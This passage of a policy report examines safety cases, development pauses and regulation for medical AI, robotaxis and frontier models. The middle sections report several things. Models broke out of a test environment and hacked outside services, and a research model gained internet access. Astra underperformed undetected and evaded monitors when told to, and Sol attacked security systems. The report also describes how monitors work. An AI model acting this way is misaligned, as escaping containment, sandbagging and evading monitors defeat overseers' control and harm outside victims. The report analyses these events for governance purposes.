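The protocol needs careful wording because small permitted declines can add up. If a system detects 87 per cent of ill patients and its plan allows each new version to be up to two percentage points worse than the last, detection could fall to 77 per cent after five updates without breaking the rule. If the plan instead compares every version with the original, detection cannot fall below 85 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a new version scoring 87 per cent in its test has a true figure of at least 85 per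 cent, the maker needs about 770 ill patients, almost four times as many as in the IDx-DR trial. If the maker tests many candidate versions on the same patients and releases the best, some of its apparent improvement will be due to luck.

It is unclear how far this applies in Utah. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones. She asked whether Nolla's AI is a medical device, and whether it needed the FDA's permission before the pilot began.

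### What a working rollout needs

The criteria for expanding or stopping a rollout need to be set before the results arrive. The published conditions of Zoox's first exemption had no such criterion for lifting the cap of 50 cars. Suppose a fleet of driverless cars is about to drive 10 million miles, over which human drivers would average about eight reported injuries, and the regulator announces that it will halt the fleet at the thirteenth injury. This rule would have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly halting a fleet that is just as safe as human drivers, and a 76 per cent chance of halting one that is twice as dangerous. A lower threshold would catch more dangerous fleets but also halt more acceptable ones. People can reasonably disagree about where to set the threshold, but they should settle it before the cars start, because after the twelfth injury a company that has promised its investors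 growth will have an incentive to argue for a higher one.

Such a threshold does not work for deaths, because they are too rare. The regulator has to learn as much as possible from each of the rarest and worst failures, so it depends on complete reports. Cruise paid only about $2.1 million in penalties for its reporting: $1.5 million to NHTSA, $500,000 to settle a federal criminal case and $112,500 in California. Losing its permits cost it much more. Regulators can also avoid relying on the company's honesty by requiring the full video and vehicle logs within a day of any injury. The DMV found out that Cruise's report was incomplete partly because another agency had seen more than it had.

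Someone outside the company must also have the power to stop the rollout, and must hear from the people who first see its problems. San Francisco's fire department saw driverless cars obstructing its engines, but the city could not veto the expansion. The DMV could suspend the permits at once, and did so when it had the facts. Utah's AI office can end Doctronic's agreement at any time for any reason. The medical board's members know most about prescribing errors, but the board could only write a letter. The office has since set up a joint working group with the board.

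Finally, stopping a rollout has to end the danger. A robotaxi company can recall its cars to the depot and change their software remotely, but it has to get them off the road first. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stalled at junctions with dead traffic lights and added to the congestion. California's new rules require companies to direct their cars out of an emergency area within two minutes of an order from local officials. Prescriptions are harder to take back. Utah could end Nolla's pilot in a day, but a patient with the wrong cream would keep using it until the company contacted them.

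## How have frontier developers decided?

In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, wrote that it had so far been confident in releasing its models because their limited capabilities meant they could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, even without safeguards. Less than a year and a half later, OpenAI released a model that it placed at the framework's highest danger level for cybersecurity. In between, OpenAI and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had to make several decisions that they could not support with either the argument from limited capability or an accepted safety case.

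### Acting as if the model were dangerous

OpenAI's framework has two capability thresholds in each area of risk. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating known threats, and Critical if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. A model at High needs safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. The safeguards are meant to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The framework sets no maximum probability for such harm.

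Anthropic had a similar system of AI Safety Levels, and it was the first developer to have a model it could not confidently assign to a level. On 22 May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under the stricter Level 3 safeguards, although it had not established that the model needed them. In one trial, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and those using Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic did not consider this proof that the model had passed the Level 3 threshold, but it could not rule that out, which it had done for every earlier model. It added separate programs, called classifiers, to block dangerous exchanges about biological and similar weapons, and it strengthened the protection of the model's weights against theft.

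OpenAI did much the same in July with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. It had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High anyway and switched on the corresponding safeguards. By December the company was planning for new models to pose a High risk in cybersecurity too (Coulton 2025, *OpenAI*). In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High in that area.

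The companies based these decisions on a comparison of two possible mistakes. Adding unnecessary safeguards would mean refusing some biologists' harmless questions until the company relaxed the filters, while leaving out necessary ones might cause irreversible harm. This is a good reason to add safeguards when the tests are unclear, but it doesn't show that the safeguards are good enough. A safety case would have to show that too, but here each company judged it for itself.

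### The same model for different people

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic withheld from the public Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It gave the model to selected organisations, many of which maintain widely used software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. Anthropic said that its safety policy did not require this restriction. The decision rested on the company's judgement of one particular danger.

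On 9 November Anthropic made such a model more widely available by releasing it under two names, with different safeguards. Anyone may use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Claude Mythos 5.2.

A hypothetical example shows why vetting can replace filtering. If one user in 10,000 wants to attack somebody, a million members of the public include 100 would-be attackers, and if safeguards stop 99 per cent of them, one succeeds. At the same rate, 5,000 employees of approved organisations would include an average of 0.5 would-be attackers. The approved group therefore poses less risk even without a filter, provided that its members are no more likely than the public to be attackers and that nobody steals an employee's account.

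This reasoning covers misuse by people but not the model itself doing something nobody asked for, because Fable and Mythos share the same weights and so presumably have much the same tendencies. Anthropic had raised this problem in April, when it described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far, meaning the one that most reliably behaved as intended, but also as probably its greatest alignment risk. A more capable model gets harder tasks and more freedom, so its mistakes, though rarer, can do more damage.

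### How OpenAI released a model it rated Critical

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled environment during a cybersecurity test and hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI was not monitoring the model responsible. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

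OpenAI was also preparing a more capable model, Astra, for release. Astra was not involved in the incident, but its development overlapped with the aftermath, and OpenAI had to decide about both together.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI knew | What it decided |
|---|---|---|
| July | Models under test had hacked five outside services | Stop the riskiest research work, and pause some training for two weeks |
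| 7 August | It could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level | Pause Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules; monitor all use of Astra as an agent |
| 18 August | It wanted more evidence of alignment | Keep the largest planned training run on hold |
| 28 August | New safety and security requirements were in force | Restart that large run |
| 1 September | Further tests put Astra at the Critical level | Announce that the safeguards were sufficient for release |
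| 3 September | Astra behaved better than its predecessor but was harder to monitor | Release it in steps |
| 20 September | A research model had gained limited access to the internet | Pause training and evaluation of the most capable models until 1 October |

In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that its model met this definition. By 1 September, the evidence was stronger. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model had found unknown vulnerabilities in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into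 working attacks during expert-led tests.

The April 2025 framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified the safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In August, OpenAI paused only the Astra activities that fell short of its new controls. It can reasonably say that it followed the rule, since it had written the new requirements by the time it confirmed the rating. But OpenAI itself wrote the standard, found that it met the standard and decided when the rule began to apply, all within 25 days.

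OpenAI divided the danger into attacks by malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model, and gave separate evidence for each. It trained Astra to refuse malicious requests more reliably. On a set of jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 per cent.

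That is a large improvement, but attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have a 59 per cent chance of getting past the model's refusals at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other safeguards besides refusals: classifiers that check the exchange, closer monitoring of accounts it considers risky, and people who look for abuse afterwards. The safety of the release depends on how well all of these work together against a persistent attacker, which a refusal rate does not measure.

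The evidence about Astra's conduct came mostly from comparisons with Sol. OpenAI built tests in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56 per cent of the tests that imitated the original benchmark, while Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks.

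These results support the claim that Astra is better than Sol. They are weaker evidence that Astra is safe enough, because it can do more damage when it misbehaves. Finding no attempts is also limited evidence of safety. By the rule of three, a model that makes no attempt in 300 tests could still make one in every hundred tasks, and a widely used model handles far more than 300 difficult tasks a day.

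OpenAI therefore added a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions and stops work that appears unauthorised. According to the safety overview, however, Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to put anything incriminating in it. When testers told Astra to underperform in evaluations, it did so undetected, and when they told it to carry out certain acts of sabotage, it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI's framework requires the argument for a High or Critical model's safeguards to hold up even if the model can undermine them. OpenAI answered that Astra did these things on instruction, and that in other tests it broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. This answer is fair if the other tests can be trusted, but a model that can underperform undetected makes tests in general less trustworthy.

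OpenAI restricted Astra most where the danger was clearest, in cybersecurity. A limited set of organisations received the model first, and paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI reserved the most advanced cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders later. It warned everyone else that the monitor would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

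The few days between these steps were too short to reveal rare faults. OpenAI then widened Astra's use to "dots", always-on agents that run on the model, and on 29 September added an appendix on them to Astra's safety documentation (OpenAI, 2026). Running an agent continuously differs from a chat or a single programming task, so results from those earlier uses carry over only in part.

### Two pauses

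OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the first pause. For two weeks after the July incident, the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Smaller training runs then resumed under stricter controls, while the largest planned run stayed on hold longer. Many other research jobs stayed paused until engineers moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI said that these measures caused great cost and delay.

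OpenAI used the time partly to extend its monitoring to work it had previously considered less risky. Simple detectors now check the model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within a further 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the cost of running the models it covers.

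Up to an hour can therefore pass between the first sign of trouble and a pause, which is a long time for software. OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* that by November it could stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. This shortens only the last step, since a person or an automated system must still notice the problem and give the order.

Anthropic did not join the August pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company argued its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that his company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". Either the two companies' models behaved differently or the companies disagreed about what justifies stopping. Outsiders could not easily tell which, because the models were not public.

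The second pause began on 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted the large run. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. It then ran frontier training without a live internet connection and used its strongest models to test the barriers continually. In what looks like an outright refusal, OpenAI also decided the same month not to release a new model, according to the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026).

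The pauses show that a leading company can stop work at considerable cost to itself. Westover thinks developers should slow down now instead of promising to stop when danger is near, and argues that such costly action is more believable than a commitment about the future. It also comes before the company knows exactly how close the danger is. Westover compares this to driving toward a cliff, where the driver should not wait until the edge to find out how well the brakes work.

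In both cases, though, an incident started the pause and OpenAI decided when to end it. The August pause ended when the company had met its new requirements, and that is better than picking a date. But the second breach of containment came within weeks, which suggests that the requirements were incomplete.

Westover argues that stopping only dangerous releases also gives companies a reason to avoid tests in which a model might misbehave. The July incident happened during a test. If OpenAI had never run that test, the company might have released later models with less monitoring and no pause.

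### The guidelines of 28 September

During the second pause, OpenAI published guidelines that it hopes will develop into safety cases for training. OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody designed, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Since the proposal covers training, developers would have to make the safety argument before any customer uses the model.

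The technical part of the argument has three layers. Developers should look for flaws in the training data and in the programs that score the model's answers, so that the model does not learn to cheat. They should keep the model in an isolated environment and attack that environment themselves to find weaknesses. Finally, they should monitor the model's behaviour and keep records that nobody can alter.

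The procedure for deciding is more unusual. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, gives this account of it:

1. The training team writes the safety argument.
2. Another member of staff writes a dissent, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the argument. They include the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
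4. During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert by a set deadline.
5. If somebody discovers a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI activates a plan to pause every affected run.

The leaders responsible for a run also answer for its safety argument in their performance reviews. Internal oversight bodies may read the argument, and auditors should get enough access to check it. After a serious incident, OpenAI should publish its findings and tell affected outsiders as soon as possible.

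Individual vetoes help most when the reviewers notice different things. If three people each have a 60 per cent chance of spotting a fatal flaw, and they judge independently, all three will miss it only about 6 per cent of the time. If they all read the same document and it omits the crucial fact, three vetoes add little protection over one. The written dissent is a sensible remedy because it gives the reviewers a second account, written by someone whose job is to find what the first left out.

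With the automatic pause, an alert that arrives at night stops the run instead of letting it continue until somebody wakes up. A tired employee could still acknowledge the alert and go back to sleep, so the rule would be stronger if the run stayed paused until somebody had explained the alert.

Everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and the company was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them. How well they work will depend on whether staff feel free to object. David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and wrote in an essay on 3 October that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026) reports that he blamed the culture more than any missing rule. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

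A letter from three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed is more directly relevant, because one of them, Jasmine Wang, had co-led its safety case programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts as they used to. They say they had followed the company's norms, and they acknowledge that other versions of the events are circulating. Whatever the truth about the dismissals, a dissent report is of little use if its author fears dismissal.

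### An argument with an expiry date

Anthropic has tried to make the overall argument publicly in its risk reports. In one, it claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates frontier models, reviewed that part of the report and published its conclusions on 20 October.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because it thought the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less weight to the safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

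A simple model shows what this agreement is worth. For a catastrophe of this kind, the model has to attempt something harmful, be able to carry it out and get past the safeguards:

risk = chance of an attempt × chance that the model is able × chance that the safeguards fail

If these chances are 5 per cent, 1 per cent and 20 per cent, the risk is one in 10,000. If a later model's chance of being able to do it is 50 per cent instead of 1 per cent, and nothing else changes, the risk rises to one in 200. To bring it back down, the developer would have to make either an attempt or a failure of the safeguards fifty times less likely, and would need evidence good enough to show this. According to METR, that evidence was missing in July.

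The figures are invented, but an argument from limited capability does get weaker with every improvement that makes a model more useful, so it has to be made again for each new model and at some point it fails. OpenAI's version failed quickly. Its April 2025 framework described the company's models as too limited to pose severe risks. Three months later, OpenAI was treating ChatGPT agent as High in biology. Ten months after the framework, it was treating a model as High in cybersecurity, and after less than 17 months it had one at Critical.

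Reviews also take time. On 20 October, METR published its conclusions about the situation in July, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 twenty days later. Outside reviewers' agreement with an argument about the summer's models could support that release only if somebody had shown that the new model was not much more capable in the relevant ways.

Anthropic is working on evidence that would last longer. It plans to check whether a representative sample of the data and rewards that shape its released models is consistent with its constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, and to describe the process in its risk reports. It aims to find serious inconsistencies that Claude itself can detect. This could catch careless mistakes in more data than any human team could read. It is a less convincing guard against subtle mistakes, because Claude may not notice a flaw that it shares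 with its training data.

### When may a company relax its own rules?

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that developers' policies set conditions for halting development and release if safeguards were insufficient. These policies contain exceptions, and the two leading companies have changed their policies.

| Policy | What should stop the company | What allows it to continue |
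|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Its models are becoming more capable faster than it can put the required safeguards in place | An extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe with AI |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A model has passed a threshold and lacks the required safeguards | Another developer passes the threshold without equivalent safeguards, so that Anthropic would add little to the risk |
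| OpenAI, April 2025 | A model is at Critical and OpenAI has not specified safeguards for that level | Another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic believes that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant | Either belief is missing |

OpenAI may use its exception only if it rigorously confirms what the rival has done, judges that lower safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announces the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

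A reasonable argument for this clause is that if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, OpenAI's filters mostly inconvenience honest users. The last condition also prevents two companies with the same clause from taking turns undercutting each other. But the least careful company's safeguards still strongly affect how far OpenAI can lower its own. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99 per cent of dangerous requests and a rival's stopped 60 per cent, OpenAI could go down to 61 per cent and remain "more protective", provided it judged that the overall risk would hardly change.

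That judgement is difficult. A High rating covers a wide range, so a rival's model might be barely above the threshold while OpenAI's is far beyond it. The rival might also repair its safeguards a month later, after OpenAI had lowered its own. For Astra, OpenAI claimed that the safeguards were sufficient in themselves and did not rely on this exception. That claim is stronger, and others can test it.

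A company can also rewrite the rule. About a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its Level 3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. In August 2026, OpenAI decided to revise its framework while applying it to Astra. Some revision is unavoidable because companies wrote their rules while guessing about models that did not exist yet. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Fortune (2025) after an earlier revision that it would be troubling if companies gave risks less priority just as their models came closer to posing them.

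The largest change is that the February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy dropped the commitment to pause. In 2023 the company had committed to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build more capable models outpaced its safety measures. Apart from the emergency exception, that commitment did not depend on what competitors were doing. Time magazine reported that Anthropic now commits to delay only if its leaders think both that it is ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told the magazine that it would not help anyone if the company stopped training models.

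Kaplan's reasoning is plausible for a company acting alone, since a pause by one developer may let a less careful one take the lead. But the new condition is hard for outsiders to check, because it depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe about models their rivals have not released. It also works badly as a rule for a whole industry, because if three companies adopt it and each thinks another is ahead, none has to delay.

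## Who can stop or restrict a frontier model?

No AI law in the European Union or the United States requires developers to get approval before releasing a frontier model. But developers have to disclose more than they did two years ago, and some authorities can act against a model once it is on the market. China requires providers of public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register before release, but the assessment is mainly about content, such as politically forbidden answers.

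For each regime below, the questions are whether anyone must approve a release, what the developer must show, and who can halt or recall the model.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic calculations. Developers do not need permission to release such a model, but they must test it, including by attacking it, reduce the risks they find, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

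Most leading developers follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Independent experts wrote it for the European Commission, which published it in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, so it has to demonstrate compliance in some other way. Under the code's safety chapter, the procedure is roughly this:

1. The developer identifies the model's systemic risks and decides what level of each would be acceptable, leaving a safety margin.
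2. It tests the model, normally with outside evaluators as well, and estimates the risks that remain.
3. It proceeds with development, release or use only if it judges these risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take further measures, such as adding safeguards or restricting or withdrawing the model.
4. Around the time of release, it sends a report with its reasons to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

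The developer's report resembles a safety case, but the developer itself decides whether the argument is acceptable. The AI Office can read the report and object, but the model may already be on sale by then. The operator of a new North Sea platform, by contrast, has to wait for the authority to accept its safety case.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how one signatory makes the judgement. OpenAI has capability tiers for most kinds of risk and does not deploy a model if the residual risk is too high. It records why it considers the risk acceptable and what might later invalidate that reasoning. The top tier for cyberattacks nearly matches the Critical level that OpenAI's Astra model reached before its release, so OpenAI can still deploy a model in that tier if it thinks the safeguards are sufficient. For some risks, the company has little basis for a judgement. It is still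 working out how to assess harmful manipulation, and most of its tiers for loss of control are provisional.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and, under Article 93 of the Act, request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion. The Commission is not yet known to have used Article 93 to take a frontier model off the market.

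A model stays on sale until the Commission finds grounds to intervene. To request new safeguards against a systemic risk, for instance, the Commission needs an evaluation that raises serious and substantiated concern, and much of the information for that evaluation has to come from the developer. A recall works only for models that run on the developer's own computers, because people who have downloaded published weights can go on using them.

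### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, a summary of their risk assessments. The law defines catastrophic risks as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger.

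Under the law, no official approves a model's release or has the power to withdraw it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including violations of a developer's own framework. A published promise to halt is therefore enforceable to a limited extent, but the developer can rewrite the promise if it publishes the change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident also leaves out some serious incidents. It mostly covers catastrophes, events that injure or kill people, and models that deceive their own developer. The break-ins by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face and four other services in July 2026 might not have qualified. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) proposed on OpenAI's behalf that developers be required to notify victims promptly when a model gets past another organisation's security and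 reaches its protected systems or data.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version banned developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the ban, brought the text close to California's law, and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that contained a similar ban.

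Even the original ban in New York's RAISE Act would not have required developers to get approval before releasing a model. The developer would have judged the risk, and the attorney general would have had to convince a court that it was unreasonable, without a probability threshold in the bill. But the ban would have given New York a legal basis for objecting to a release itself, which the state now lacks. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents.

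Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first law in the country to require independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices. The law takes effect at the start of 2027 and the annual audits begin in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The auditors will check whether a developer keeps its own safety commitments. A company that has promised to halt training at a specific level of risk could therefore fail an audit that a company with vaguer promises would pass. An annual audit also cannot block a release, and may come many months after it.

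### What Washington requires

No federal rule requires developers to submit frontier models for testing or approval. President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that lets the government vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release, but Newsday (2026) reports that participation is voluntary. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) notes that the review period in an earlier draft was 90 days. Trump had postponed signing that version after objections from industry and from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

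Government testers may well find flaws that the developer missed. But a developer can decline the test or release the model despite a bad result. Outsiders cannot easily tell which models the scheme covers, because officials decide that through a classified process. In a letter published by the advocacy group ARI in September, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition asked the president to release the confidential framework behind the reviews.

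Congress has not filled the gap. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a bipartisan discussion draft, has sections on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection. It would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). This could reduce safety if the federal verification is weaker than the Illinois audits it might replace.

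The US government has used export controls, which Congress did not design for AI safety, to stop a released model. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners. Faegre Drinker reports that three days later the government issued an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models. US export rules can treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for every customer to comply.

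Anthropic understood the government's concern to be a possible jailbreak of Fable 5. It disputed the basis for the directive, saying that the reported technique exposed only minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Outsiders had no published standard or evidence for judging who was right. The directive shows that the US government can take a frontier model offline within days, but a developer could not have known in advance what it had to demonstrate to avoid this.

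### Two lawsuits

Courts can also order a company to stop. On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

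California's Unfair Competition Law allows a judge to prohibit an unfair practice before it causes a catastrophe. But a private plaintiff can sue only if it has lost money or property because of the practice. An organisation can sometimes meet this test by showing that it diverted staff time to fight the practice, as the state's supreme court held in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). A nonprofit that met this test would still have to persuade a judge that developing frontier models is legally unfair, and that a court should halt an industry when legislators have chosen only to make it more transparent.

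California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, concerns harm that has already happened. The state alleges that the July attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). OpenAI's admission that it underestimated the model may not help its defence, since courts usually judge foreseeability by what a careful company would have anticipated.

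In early December, both suits were only a few weeks old and no ruling had been reported in either. The California case seems easier to decide because it concerns a specific event with identifiable victims. If the state wins, other developers would have a financial reason to contain models during tests, whereas the disclosure laws give them only a weak one.

### A power to block training

In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, wrote that transparency laws had been all that seemed possible and were not enough. On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a much stronger law. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, an investment newsletter, summarises its main provisions:

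- Developers would assess the risks of every frontier model when training or internal use begins, even if they never release it.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.
- The government could block a release or a training run, through a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions.
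- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with the access of an employee, much as bank examiners do.
- A qualified agency would hold back models that reach a capability threshold without matching safety and security.

Parekh thinks the powers to test and block come close to a licence to train. Under this law, the July attack would at least have fallen within somebody's jurisdiction, because the models responsible were still being tested. A defined procedure would also improve on the June export directive. The outline does not specify how strong the developer's evidence must be, which would largely determine whether the agency ever refused anything.

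Amodei also wants a waiting period before a new frontier model may help to improve its successors. The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves without human guidance. The proposed legal wait is 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will start with a 14-day wait as a voluntary experiment.

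Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Anthropic's 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that self-improving AI might need six more generations to reach a critical level of capability. Anthropic's wait would then add at most 12 weeks in total, and the proposed legal wait would add about 12 to 18 months. The real delay would probably be shorter, because the previous model could continue the research during the wait. The wait is more useful for giving testers time to find problems in a new model before it influences the next one.

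Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he thinks the United States should pause as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He and Lifland disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to make very capable models safe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei does not really argue for his claim that careful work will make AI turn out well. If Lifland is right about the time needed, an agency that applied its thresholds honestly would have to block training for years, and American law could not bind Chinese developers in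 the meantime.

### Who would write the thresholds?

Other critics think the proposal goes too far. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that it was poorly received outside Anthropic. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Sacks called it "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape the rules to suit themselves. In October he had objected to a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that he said this would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

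The complaint about a fixed compute threshold is reasonable, because the threshold covers more companies every year as computing gets cheaper. Legislators could address much of it by adding a revenue test like California's, but a well-funded company with little revenue might then train a dangerous model under lighter rules.

24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic pitches Congress on when Washington could block a frontier AI model* (2026), relaying a Politico report, says that under the draft the government could block a model only above a threshold of $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths or serious injuries. The figures are not unusual, since California uses nearly the same ones to define catastrophic risk. But if officials have to prove that a new model exceeds the threshold, they face the same shortage of evidence as a developer trying to prove that it doesn't, and the side with the burden of proof will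 usually lose. The outline of 30 November seems broader, since Parekh reads it as allowing the government to act even without an imminent risk.

### Limits that depend on measuring capability

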